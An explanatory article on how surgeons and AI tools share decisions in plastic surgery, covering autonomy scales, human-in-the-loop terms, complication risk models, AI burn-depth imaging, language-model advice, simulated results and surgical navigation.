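# How surgeons and AI systems divide the work in plastic surgery

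## Plastic surgery, AI tools and what it means to be in the loop

Plastic surgery repairs, rebuilds and reshapes skin, soft tissue and, in the face and hand, bone. Reconstructive surgery restores form and function affected by injury, burns, cancer surgery or birth defects. For example, surgeons may close a cleft lip, cover a shin bone exposed in a crash, or build a new breast after a mastectomy. Aesthetic surgery changes the look of a healthy body, as in a facelift or a rhinoplasty (an operation to reshape the nose). Many surgeons do both, and the two overlap because a rebuilt breast also has to look right to the patient.

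Plastic surgeons judge a great deal by eye, including whether two sides match, how a scar is maturing, and whether a patch of skin is pale because too little blood gets in or blue because blood cannot drain out. *Artificial intelligence in plastic surgery* (Raposio, Antonini and Bertulla, 2026) describes the specialty as visual by nature and reliant on rich data, from photographs and 3D scans to CT and fluorescence imaging. This is much of why image-reading software suits it.

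Success is harder to define in plastic surgery than in most other surgery. Two people with the same nose can want different noses, and a patient can be unhappy with an operation that had no technical fault. Raposio and colleagues worry that very realistic computer previews will raise hopes that surgery cannot meet. The difficulty of defining success also affects AI, since most of this software learns from examples with known answers, such as whether a wound became infected, and there is no comparable answer for which nose is best.

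Free flap surgery is among the most demanding reconstructive operations. The surgeon moves tissue from one part of the body to another, cutting its blood vessels and joining them to vessels at the new site. A thin skin graft can survive on nutrients from the tissue beneath it, but a flap is thicker and needs its own circulation. The vessels are often two or three millimetres across, so the surgeon sews them under a microscope. If a clot blocks the join, the flap can die within hours. Most of these clots form in the first few days, and a prompt second operation can often save the flap, so staff check its colour, warmth and blood flow day and night.

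### The kinds of AI in use

Risk models use facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a complication, such as a failed flap or an infected wound. They are a form of decision support, which is software that gives clinicians an estimate, warning or recommendation but leaves the decision to them.

Image analysis covers programs that measure a face, find blood vessels on a scan or judge a wound from a photograph. An early example in Jarvis, Thornburg and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery*, is a phone application for watching free flaps. Its developers trained it on photographs of people's hands with the arteries or veins blocked to different degrees, and on new subjects it reached a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%. Sensitivity is the share of true problems a test flags, and specificity the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged. Neither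 figure tells a nurse how far to believe an alarm. For that she needs the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real problems, and it depends on how common trouble is. Suppose 10 checks in every 1,000 fall on a flap in trouble. Software with those two scores would then raise about 9 true alarms and 20 false ones, so roughly one alarm in three would be real. With 50 troubled checks in 1,000 the share rises to about 70%. (A hand with a blocked artery is also not a transplanted flap, so the original scores may not carry over.)

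Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Clinics can use them to answer patients' questions, simplify medical jargon and draft notes. *Advantages and ethics of artificial intelligence in plastic and reconstructive surgery* (Treger, Harris and Thaller, 2025) reports that ChatGPT scored higher than junior trainees on the American exam for plastic surgery residents, but lower than those in their final years. Newer models have long since replaced the versions tested.

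The fourth kind is robot control, in which software moves an instrument. The software may only filter the tremor out of a surgeon's hand movements, or it may harvest hair follicles by itself. Raposio and colleagues note that most tools across all these uses still lack outside validation and prospective trials.

### Splitting a task into four functions

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better and what machines do better. People were better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines were better at speed, force and repetition. The list suggests a simple rule of giving each job to whichever is better at it. That rule treats each job as indivisible, and the list is partly out of date because software now recognises many patterns as well as people do.

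In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten steps between a human doing everything and a computer doing everything. In the version shown in a workshop presentation for space engineers, GSAW (2020), the computer offers options at the second step and also suggests one of them at the third. The presenter adds that the old advice to seek the best combination of human and automatic control relies on explicit objectives, which one seldom has, a problem aesthetic surgeons would recognise. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) so that a designer could automate each one to a different degree.

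Medicine has its own version. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, issued a technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, on medical equipment with some autonomy: IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). As Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, summarise it, the report describes autonomy by four functions:

- **Generate**: produce the options.
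- **Select**: choose one of them.
- **Execute**: carry it out.
- **Monitor**: watch how it goes.

A human, a machine or the two together can perform each function. One of the IEC's examples is the automated external defibrillator. In the common type, the device reads the heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed, and a bystander presses the button. The machine has made the selection, even though a person carries it out. The same can happen in an operating theatre.

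### Levels of autonomy

A single grade is quicker to use than four separate answers. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the machine does everything), modeled on the scale for self-driving cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, restated each level in terms of the four functions. The table follows their version.

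| Level | Generate | Select | Execute | Monitor | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Sewing a wound by hand |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with robot's help | Surgeon, with robot's help | The da Vinci robot, whose arms copy the surgeon's hand movements |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot, under supervision | A robot sews a line of stitches where the surgeon has indicated |
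| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot, under supervision | The ARTAS robot harvests hair follicles for transplant |
| 4, high autonomy | Robot | Robot; surgeon approves | Robot | Robot, under supervision | A "robotic resident" operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot | A robot performs the whole operation alone |

Most robots in use are near the top of the table. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. ARTAS, a plastic surgery robot, was one of the three at level 3.

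Researchers grade the same kinds of robot differently. Yang and colleagues put robots that a surgeon steers from a console at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. Lee and colleagues put robots that mill bone to a plan at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0*, an article on the digital operating room, puts them at level 4. If a surgeon approves a single plan that the machine has already chosen, the system is level 3 under the 2017 definitions and level 4 under the 2024 ones.

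A level of autonomy also describes the most a machine can do, which may be more than it did in a particular operation. The scale was built for robots, so it is of little use for describing a risk model that never touches the patient. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such scales help anyone to design or run highly automated systems. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, calls for separate reporting of what the robot can do, what the AI recommends, how far the work runs without human input, and who approves, overrides and answers for the result. Kiyoyuki Chinzei, who led the group drafting the first international safety standard for surgical robots, stresses in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019) that a higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily bring higher risk.

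### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes how much control the surgeon has over the AI's actions. The surgeon is *in the loop* when nothing the AI proposes takes effect until the surgeon approves it or carries it out. The surgeon is *on the loop* when the AI acts by itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it. The surgeon is *out of the loop* when the AI acts and no surgeon can step in.

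Two further terms describe how control passes back to a person. An override is a clinician's decision to reject the system's output or stop its action. A deferral rule makes the AI hand a case to a human instead of answering it, for instance when its estimate is too uncertain.

A surgeon can be in the loop for one part of an operation and on the loop for another. With ARTAS, the surgeon is in the loop while settling the plan and on the loop while the robot harvests. The roles can also change within a single task. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) sketches a robot for operations through a flexible or rigid scope, outside plastic surgery. The surgeon asks for a piece of tissue to be held back, and the software works out where each instrument should go and in which direction to pull. The robot makes these small choices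 within limits approved beforehand, and the surgeon can override it at any moment. The paper describes this surgeon as "in- or on-the-loop", and both terms fit, depending on the size of the decision.

Psychologists use the phrase differently. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley say a person can be out of the loop while still formally in charge. They count supervising, passive monitoring and even accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. A surgeon who clicks "approve" on a finished plan is in the loop by the definition above, but by theirs may already have lost touch with the task.

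### A breast reconstruction, function by function

A patient who has had a mastectomy may want a breast made from a flap of skin and fat from her lower abdomen. Without AI, her surgeon generates the options by studying a CT scan for small arteries that come up through the abdominal muscle and could feed the flap. The patient first selects this operation over an implant or no reconstruction, and the surgeon then selects the artery. The surgical team executes the plan by lifting the flap, joining its artery and vein to vessels in the chest, and shaping the breast. Nurses and surgeons then monitor the flap for several days.

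Now add planning software. Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, wrote four scenarios for a survey of Romanian adults about facial reconstruction. They have published the plan of the study and no results, but the scenarios transfer easily to the breast:

1. The software marks the vessels on the scan, and the surgeon makes every decision.
2. The software proposes several plans, and the surgeon chooses one.
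3. The software simulates how the new breast would look, and the surgeon settles the final plan after seeing the simulations.
4. The software writes the plan, and the surgeon reviews it but rarely changes it.

A hospital could tell the patient in all four cases that the surgeon decides. In the first, the surgeon has done all the choosing and most of the thinking. In the second, she chooses freely from a list she did not write, and she may never consider the best vessel if the list omits it. By the fourth, her only part in the selection is that she could reject it. To judge whether she has real control, one would want to know whether she studied the scan before she saw the plan, whether she could see the alternatives, and how often she changes the plan. A low rate of changes would not settle the question by itself, because a surgeon may also leave a plan alone when it is good.

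The danger in the second and fourth arrangements is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system against other evidence or to miss what it did not flag. Acting on a wrong recommendation is a commission error, as when the surgeon builds the flap on a poor vessel because the software recommended it.

After the operation, the division of work can shift again. Suppose a camera photographs the flap every hour and software raises an alarm when the colour changes. The surgeon alone decides whether to take the patient back to theatre, but the software now affects which decisions reach her. If the nurses have come to rely on the camera and it misses a blocked vein, nobody calls her. This is an omission error, a failure to notice or act because the system gave no warning.

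Surgeons have handed over execution less than any other function. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of training for robotic surgery, reports that experimental robots have joined pieces of bowel under supervision and in controlled conditions, which is far less than managing an operation. If a robot did sew the artery of a free flap, the surgeon would move from in the loop to on the loop only during the sewing.

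### What automation leaves to the surgeon

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a difficulty with that position. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the machine fails. Taking over is the hardest part because it comes without much warning, in a situation that is already abnormal, and falls to someone who has been watching instead of doing. The operator may also be out of practice. Losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it is now known as deskilling.

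An experiment from outside medicine supports part of this. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the researchers gave different functions to the computer and made the automation fail from time to time. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered worse. Performance was also worse when the human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This is thin evidence about surgeons, because the experiment was small and simulated, and a surgeon beside a robot knows far more about the task than the participants did. Still, Chinzei raises the same concern about medical devices, pointing to fatal air accidents in which crews lost track of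 what was happening.

If a robot sewed every straightforward artery in free flap surgery, the surgeon would have to take over the ones it could not finish, such as a vessel that tore under the needle. The surgeon would be repairing that vessel by hand with the flap already cut off from its blood supply.

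## Before the operation: AI advice on whether and how to operate

Before most operations, the surgeon has time to reconsider the plan, order another scan or ask a colleague. The software's advice doesn't affect the patient until she acts on it, so she is in the loop almost by default. The harder questions at this stage are how good the advice is and how much of the decision it covers.

### Predicting complications and satisfaction

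A surgeon planning a breast reconstruction wants to know how likely the patient is to get an infection, or to lose the implant or flap. One tool for estimating this is the Breast Reconstruction Risk Assessment (BRA) score. The surgeon enters the patient's age, height, weight, smoking, diabetes, heart disease, earlier radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and a few other facts, and the tool returns a percentage risk for each complication in the first 30 days. It uses logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight estimated from past patients. Newer machine learning models fit more complicated patterns in much the same data.

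Researchers judge these models on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the complication than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that ranks patients well can still predict twice the true risk for everyone, so researchers also check calibration, which is whether the predicted percentages are right. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten of the patients given a 10% risk have the complication.

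Asfour, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models of adverse outcomes following surgery and radiotherapy for breast cancer*, reviewed 33 studies and judged most of the models unready for wide use. Few developers had tested their models on patients from elsewhere. The table compares three models from that review with one that predicts implant loss, from Berkane, Scarabosio and colleagues (2026), *Machine Learning to Predict Implant-Based Breast Reconstruction Failure*, and one that predicts well-being, from Xu, Pfob and colleagues (2023), *Enhanced Surgical Decision-Making Tools in Breast Cancer*.

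| Model | Data behind it | What it predicts | AUC in development | AUC on other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRA score | 16,069 patients in a US database | Infection, later also other complications, within 30 days | 0.68 for infection | 0.69–0.78 for two-stage implants; 0.49–0.59 for abdominal free flaps |
| Breast Cancer Surgery Risk Calculator | 163,613 patients in the same database | Four groups of complications within 30 days | 0.67–0.84 | About 0.70 in 60,144 later patients from that database |
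| Flap-failure model of 2020 | 1,012 patients | Failure of an abdominal flap | 0.67 | Not tested |
| Berkane and colleagues | 381 procedures at one institution | Loss of the implant within a year | 0.86 | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | About 1,500 patients at 11 sites | Better or worse well-being after two years | 0.68–0.77 | 0.64–0.82 at the eleventh site |

The BRA score predicted complications reasonably well for women who had a tissue expander and then an implant. For abdominal free flaps, its ranking of patients by risk was close to chance. Those operations take longer and have complications of their own, including problems at the site the tissue came from. Another team tried the score on implants placed in front of the chest muscle and found that half of the early complications were dying skin, which the score does not cover. The score also covers only the first 30 days after surgery.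 When researchers followed implant patients for a year, fewer than a third of the complications had occurred in the first month.

*Predictive value of the American college of surgeons "surgical risk calculator"* describes a test of a general US calculator on German plastic surgery patients. The calculator predicted a hospital stay of 1.4 days, but the patients stayed for 7. This is probably due more to differences in when German and American hospitals send people home than to how ill the patients were. However, the calculator was also poor at ranking patients by risk for almost every complication.

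A single accuracy figure can hide such weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Reconstruction* (Peet, Sidoti and colleagues, 2025) gives the flap-failure model's accuracy as 95%, while Asfour and colleagues give its AUC as 0.67. Both figures can be correct because flap failure is rare. If 3 flaps in 100 fail, a program that predicts success every time is 97% accurate but misses all three failures.

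Berkane and colleagues report the best AUC in the table, but they estimated nine coefficients from 381 reconstructions, of which only 21 failed. Their model flagged 82% of the reconstructions that failed and 18% of those that succeeded. At a failure rate of 5.5%, only about one in five of the women it flags would lose the implant. If a surgeon steered every flagged woman towards a flap, about four women would have their operation changed unnecessarily for each one who needed the change. The paper also gives the joint effect of age and body mass index a minus sign in its table and a plus sign in its equation, so it is not a safe basis for calculating a risk by hand.

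Xu and colleagues tried to predict how women's well-being would change from before surgery to two years after. They measured it with the BREAST-Q, a questionnaire on which patients score their own well-being from 0 to 100, and counted a change of 3 or 4 points as meaningful, depending on the scale. By that standard, half of the women improved in psychosocial well-being and 30% got worse. The models predicted physical improvement best (AUC 0.81 to 0.82) and psychosocial change worst (0.64 to 0.66), and a neural network did no better than penalised logistic regression. A woman's score before surgery had the most influence on the prediction, which may be partly because someone who starts near 100 has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. The analysis left out about half of the 3,058 women in the parent study, including all who had not filled in the questionnaire both times, and they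 may have fared differently.

Such a model's prediction is not enough on its own to choose the operation. Women with implants and women with flaps differ in build, health and wishes, which is partly why they had different operations. Changing "implant" to "flap" in the model shows how women who had flaps tended to do, and a particular patient might not do the same. Peet and colleagues describe related work in which 30% of women were clearly less satisfied with their breasts a year after surgery. The developers suggested that their model could have pointed these women to a different reconstruction, but the prediction alone does not support that, for the same reason.

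Besides the percentage, the surgeon therefore needs to know whether the model was built on data from patients like hers having this operation, how often the complication happens in her own unit, and which risks she and the patient can lower, for instance if the patient stops smoking.

### Drafting a plan from scans

When surgeons make a breast from abdominal tissue, they must choose which small arteries, called perforators, will feed the flap. The usual operation is the DIEP flap, named after the deep inferior epigastric artery, from which the perforators branch. A technician or radiologist normally goes through the CT scan slice by slice and marks each perforator. Peet and colleagues summarise a study in which an algorithm marked the perforators and the researchers checked its map against the vessels surgeons found during the operation. The algorithm did about as well as the imaging team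 and took much less time.

The map lists candidate vessels. The surgeon still has to weigh a wide vessel that requires more cutting because it runs a long way through the muscle against a narrower one that is easier to reach. She also has to consider whether old scars have cut off part of the flap's blood supply. A second method that does not share the scan's errors can show whether the map is wrong. In one study, the team cooled the abdomen and used a thermal camera to find the spots that warmed up first. Most of these spots matched vessels seen on ultrasound and CT.

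Software can also outline the breast on an MRI scan and calculate its volume, which helps surgeons choose an implant to match the other side. In the work Peet and colleagues cite, the outlines agreed closely with a radiologist's. But two breasts of equal volume can still look different, because an implant often looks fuller and rounder than a natural breast that has dropped.

Facial bone surgery needs a longer chain of steps, and Dina and colleagues cite software for each one. One program separates the bones on a CT scan, and another finds landmarks, which are fixed points that surgeons measure from. Others propose a plan from the measurements or simulate the new face. An early error carries through to the later steps. If the program puts a landmark at the chin two millimetres too far left, the measurements show a crooked jaw, and the plan moves healthy bone to straighten it. The surgeon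 can catch this by checking the landmarks before she looks at the plan. She also has to judge how the teeth will meet, whether the patient will breathe well and how the soft tissue will settle. A plan based on average proportions may also change a feature that the patient wants to keep, such as a jaw like his father's.

### Judging the depth of a burn

Burns that heal within about three weeks scar less, so surgeons try to identify slower-healing burns early and cover them with skin grafts. Very shallow and very deep burns are usually easy to tell apart. For those in between, the 2014 paper *A Systematic Review of the Evolution of Laser Doppler Techniques* put the accuracy of experienced burn surgeons' bedside assessments at only 65 to 70%. The established aid is laser Doppler imaging, which measures blood flow in the skin.

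DeepView, a device from the Texas company Spectral AI, shines light of several wavelengths on the burn and records the reflected light. Software then highlights the areas unlikely to heal within 21 days without surgery. The picture takes 0.2 seconds and the analysis 20 to 25 seconds, according to the company's announcement (Spectral AI, 2026). *Covariate Analysis of Performance of Multi-Spectral Imaging System Augmented with Artificial Intelligence* (Carter, Shupp and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm of this kind trained on patients from 11 burn centres. An independent panel used biopsies or the state of the wound at 21 days to determine which areas were deep. The algorithm's sensitivity did not vary significantly with age, gender, race or skin tone. The researchers left the analysis of specificity for later.

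The US Food and Drug Administration authorised DeepView on 21 May 2026. Its order, FDA (2026), allows the device as an aid alongside clinical assessment but not as a stand-alone diagnosis. The outline it highlights is not exact enough to show a surgeon how much tissue to cut away. Makers of similar devices must show that clinicians judge wounds better with the device than without it, not only that the software is accurate.

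Spectral AI had announced its trial results before it applied. MedTech Dive reports that the trial covered 164 patients, 49 of them children. Judged image by image, DeepView had a sensitivity of 86.6% against 40.8% for burn physicians, and a specificity of 61.2% against 79.1%. Suppose that 20 of every 100 images show skin that will not heal:

| | Deep burns found, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
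| DeepView | 17 | 31 |
| Burn physicians | 8 | 17 |

The company attributed the physicians' better specificity to caution about calling a burn deep. If so, part of the difference comes from how much evidence the physicians and the AI each require for that call, though probably not all of it, because the AI's gain in sensitivity is so large. Whether the higher sensitivity is worth the extra false positives depends on what happens after the AI calls a burn deep. A referral or a second look two days later is a small burden. Operating would mean grafting 31 burns that would have healed by themselves, each with a new wound where the graft was taken.

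The FDA's order states that an image without a highlighted region "indicates the absence of deep burn tissue", but at a sensitivity of 86.6%, the software misses about 13% of the images that do show it. A doctor who sends such a patient home because no region was highlighted has made an omission error.

Accuracy figures from British burn centres need careful reading because almost all the skin assessed healed. Tan, Supparamaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Multispectral Imaging for Burn Wound Assessment*, followed 93 adults and reported that the program classified 95.7% of pixels correctly. However, only 31.4% of the pixels it highlighted showed skin that failed to heal (the positive predictive value). The study left out patients who were having surgery, which removed many of the deep burns. Its figures imply that only about 2% of all pixels showed skin that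 failed to heal, so a program that highlighted nothing would have been right about 98% of the time. The same imbalance inflates the negative predictive value of 99.5%, the share of unhighlighted pixels that did heal. The program did less well on hands, feet, faces and joints, where scars matter most. In a pilot with 33 patients, Supparamaniam, Tan and Lewis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Multispectral Imaging for Burn Wound Assessment*, found a specificity of 91.4% in these areas, against 96.1% in the larger evaluation.

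An abstract from the *21st Congress of the European Burns Association (EBA)* reports results for whole wounds, which are easier to relate to a clinic. A regional burns centre tried DeepView on 30 wounds. All 13 that it left unmarked healed without surgery, and so did 6 of the 17 that it marked. The remaining 11 counted as correct predictions, but any marked wound that a surgeon grafted counted as correct, even if it would have healed without surgery.

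Accurate software may not change what doctors do. In *The First Reader Study of Burn Wounds with Predictive Artificial Intelligence Analysis*, Savetamal, Carter and colleagues (2026) showed photographs of ten burns to 54 emergency physicians and 46 burn surgeons, then showed them the same photographs with the software's marks added. The chance of a correct assessment rose from 61% to 89%. This is encouraging, but nobody judged the burns twice without the software, and ten burns is a small sample. If the software happened to be right about most of them, anyone who copied it would have improved. One of the researchers, Michael DiMaio, chairs Spectral AI's board.

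Other burn-image programs work from ordinary photographs. *Artificial Intelligence in Burn and Wound Care*, a 2026 review, reports that these programs often do worse with different cameras, lighting or patients. A device with its own camera and light avoids part of that problem.

Even if the prediction that a burn will not heal in three weeks is right, the choice of whether to operate early may still be open. Salemans, Verwilligen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Decision-Making in the Management of Deep Partial-Thickness Burns*, explain that Dutch burn centres offer these patients either early surgery or waiting. Early surgery closes the wound sooner and may lower the risk of infection, but it can remove skin that would have recovered. Waiting can shrink the area that needs a graft, but it means more weeks of wound care. The team built a decision aid with a handout, a website and a summary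 of the patient's preferences, and 28 of the 42 patients who received it used it. In earlier interviews, some patients had wanted detailed information, while others had preferred to leave the decision to the clinician.

### Asking a language model

An LLM takes whatever the surgeon types, sometimes with a photograph, and returns a recommendation with reasons. Early studies mostly tested the models' knowledge. *Human vs Machine* (Duran, Demiröz and colleagues, 2025) gave 22 multiple-choice questions to plastic surgery residents, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, before and after letting them read the relevant articles. Both models scored higher than the residents both times, although the residents improved after reading. Newer models have since replaced these versions and would probably score higher. But unlike a real patient's case, an exam question comes with the important facts already picked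 out and a single correct answer.

Later tests are closer to practice. *From Prompts to Practice* (Marcaccini, Corradini and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-5, Gemini and Grok with plastic surgeons in choosing local flaps, pieces of neighbouring skin that the surgeon slides or turns into a wound, using ten photographs of suspected skin cancers. A surgeon makes this choice partly by pinching the skin to feel how much is spare, which is impossible with a photograph. *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction* (Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues, 2026) compared three LLMs as advisers in a blinded test. This kind of comparison can show which model advises best, but not whether surgeons decide better with an LLM than without one.

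*Artificial intelligence-based decision support in simulated free flap Re-exploration* (2026) tested three LLMs on invented emergencies in which a flap was in trouble after head and neck reconstruction. Experts rated all three highly at recognising the problem. The models differed more in putting the next steps in order, which hints at a weakness there. The researchers see a use for them in supporting junior doctors under senior supervision, but advise against using them as independent decision-makers.

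In the clinic, unlike in a test, the surgeon writes up the case herself and can include only what she has noticed. If she has missed that the patient takes a blood thinner, the advice won't account for it unless the LLM prompts her for it. Her wording also narrows the answer. If she writes "I am planning a DIEP flap, any concerns?", the reply may cover only that flap and never mention that an implant would suit this patient better. She will learn more by describing the patient first, then asking what the options are and what information is missing. She should also open any reference that the answer depends on, since Peet and colleagues warn that LLMs still sometimes generate fake ones.

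### Simulated results and the aesthetic patient

Surgeons used to show patients photographs of other people's results. Crisalix, a commercial program, uses a picture of the patient's own breasts to produce an image of how they would probably look after a chosen operation. Peet and colleagues think such images will help patients form realistic expectations. Dina and colleagues cite similar simulations of the face.

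A clinic can measure how close the simulated image comes to the surgical result. In one study in the review by Asfour and colleagues, researchers simulated how a breast would heal after surgeons removed a tumour, then scanned the real breast 6 to 12 months later. The simulated and real surfaces differed by about 3 to 4 millimetres on average, which is impressive, but the study had four patients. A surgeon using simulations could do the same check on her own patients, including those with disappointing results. Until she has, she must account for what the image leaves out, such as scars, swelling, and thick skin that will make the nasal tip look less defined.

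Even a perfect simulation would show only what an operation would do, not whether the patient wants that result. What she wants depends on things a photograph doesn't show, such as whose nose hers resembles, or whether she hopes to look different or to look as she did at thirty. If two people with the same nose want different results, a program given only their photographs must give both the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least one of them no matter how much data it is trained on.

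Software could report what most people with a similar nose have asked for, but that fails for anyone whose wishes are unusual. An LLM might get further by asking questions, as a surgeon does, but then the goal comes from the patient's answers, not the image. Researchers who study surgical results also separate the patient's view from the appearance. In *Satisfaction with cosmetic outcomes of breast reconstruction*, Eltahir, Bosma and colleagues (2020) had women rate their own satisfaction and an independent panel rate the appearance.

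Simulated pictures can also change what patients want. A patient comes in about a bump on her nose, sees a simulation that also brings her chin forward, and leaves wanting both changes. She had never considered changing her chin, but by the time the surgeon asks what she wants, she thinks of it as her own idea. This is easier to notice if the surgeon asks her what bothers her before anyone opens the program.

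A patient's wish for surgery is sometimes a sign of body dysmorphic disorder. People with the disorder suffer serious distress over a flaw in their appearance that others find slight or cannot see. They may spend hours a day checking mirrors or hiding the flaw. Surgery rarely relieves the distress, so a surgeon needs to recognise the disorder before agreeing to operate.

Screening usually starts with a short questionnaire about how much time the patient spends thinking about the flaw and what it stops her from doing. Software can score the answers, and an LLM could ask follow-up questions. Image analysis can show that a nose is a millimetre off centre, but many people without the disorder want small flaws corrected. The diagnosis also requires distress, which an image doesn't show. Patients may also play down their symptoms if they think honest answers will keep them from getting the operation.

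Even a good screen produces many false alarms. If 10 of 100 patients have the disorder, a screen with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 patients who have it and 9 who do not. A flag therefore justifies a longer conversation and perhaps a referral to a psychiatrist or psychologist, but it is a poor reason to refuse surgery outright.

### The same risk, two choices

Anna and Beth are each about to have a mastectomy followed by radiotherapy. They have the same age, weight and medical history, so a risk model gives them both a 20% risk of losing an implant and a 3% risk of losing an abdominal flap. In this example, those figures are exactly right.

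Anna looks after a small child alone, and she dreads a long operation and weeks without lifting. If the implant failed, she could live with a flat chest. Beth has help at home and does not mind a scar on her abdomen, but losing a new breast would be very hard for her. Their surgeon asks each to score the four possible results from 0 to 100. The scores here are invented.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
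| Implant succeeds | 90 | 90 |
| Implant lost | 60 | 10 |
| Flap succeeds | 70 | 85 |
| Flap lost | 30 | 10 |
| Average for the implant (80% success, 20% loss) | 84 | 74 |
| Average for the flap (97% success, 3% loss) | 69 | 83 |

Anna should choose the implant and Beth the flap, though neither has misunderstood the risk. Beth would switch to the implant if its risk fell below about 9%, while Anna would keep it until the risk passed 70%. So correcting the estimate from 20% to 15% would change neither choice, but correcting it to 8% would change Beth's.

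Getting such scores from real patients is slow. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* describes forty women who valued pictures of different results in an exercise that took 20 to 40 minutes and that some found difficult. The method, called the standard gamble, measures how large a risk of a very bad outcome someone would accept for a chance of escaping the state in the picture. On a scale up to 1, the median value was 0.86 for no reconstruction and 0.92 for a poor result with the patient's own tissue. All of the women were considering or having reconstruction, so the medians largely leave out the views of those who prefer to stay flat.

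Simpler decision aids, which ask patients to rate what matters to them, do not always add much to good counselling. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, a randomised trial with 134 women, found no significant difference between the two groups in how conflicted the women felt about their decision. Both groups felt little conflict to begin with.

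BREASTChoice, an American decision aid, comes closest to what Anna and Beth need. It calculates the patient's risk of major complications from her health record, asks how she feels about that risk, the recovery time and the appearance, and puts the risk and her answers on a summary page for her and the surgeon. Baumann, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between pace and reach of patient decision aids*, report that it improved the quality of patients' decisions in trials. After the trials, the clinicians could not get their hospitals to pay for its upkeep. Some surgeons did not open the record until after the consultation, and at one site the summary page reached them blank.

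## During the operation: guidance shown to the surgeon

Guidance software displays information on a screen, in a headset or directly on the patient's skin. The surgeon does all the cutting, so she remains involved throughout the operation. But she may have only seconds to question what the software shows, and she often uses it because she can't see the relevant anatomy herself.

Some of this software needs only the camera video. Medtronic's first algorithm cleared for live use on its Hugo surgical robot tracks the instruments in the video and marks where one has left the view. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Medtronic vice president George Murgatroyd compared it to a blind-spot aid in a car and said it gives no advice. A surgeon who doubts the mark can turn the camera to check.

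Other systems show what lies beneath the surface, which requires a scan. One is TESSA, which the FDA authorised in 2026 for keyhole surgery on joints. Its AI software builds a 3D model of the patient's anatomy from an MRI or CT scan, and the system lays the model over live video from inside the joint (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*).

### From the scan to the mark on the screen

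A surgeon about to cut the jawbone may want to see where a nerve runs inside it. The guidance system starts from a scan, which records the body as a stack of slices, so anything much thinner than a slice may blur or vanish. The scan also shows the body as it was on the day of the scan, and by the time of the operation a tumour may have grown or a swelling gone down.

Software then marks which points in the scan belong to the nerve, the bone and the artery. Machine learning is well suited to this step. An error can put the nerve in the wrong place or leave out a branch, and a wrong label looks as sharp on the screen as a correct one.

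Next, the system must align the scan with the patient on the table, a step called registration. Typically the surgeon touches several points on the face with a tracked pointer, and the software shifts and turns the scan until the points match. The fit can be good at those points and worse elsewhere. If the scan is rotated by one degree about a point on the face, a structure 10 centimetres deeper is about 1.7 millimetres from where the screen shows it. Software can also misalign one scan with another. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0323-2026* (2025), a copy of a US recall record, describes how Surgical Theater's navigation program could shift one layer of images against another when it applied a large rotation.

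The system also has to track the instrument. Cameras or a magnetic field locate a marker on it, and the software calculates the position of the tip from the instrument's known shape. If the measured angle of the marker is off by one degree, the tip of a 15-centimetre instrument appears 2.6 millimetres from its true position. In January 2026, Alphatec Spine recalled a bone chisel for spine surgery because the geometry of its tracking attachment was incorrect, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1343-2026* (2026).

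Finally, the system draws the mark over the surgeon's view. In a headset, the mark may drift as she moves her head. A flat mark also gives little sense of depth, so she may mistake a vessel two centimetres deep for one just under the surface.

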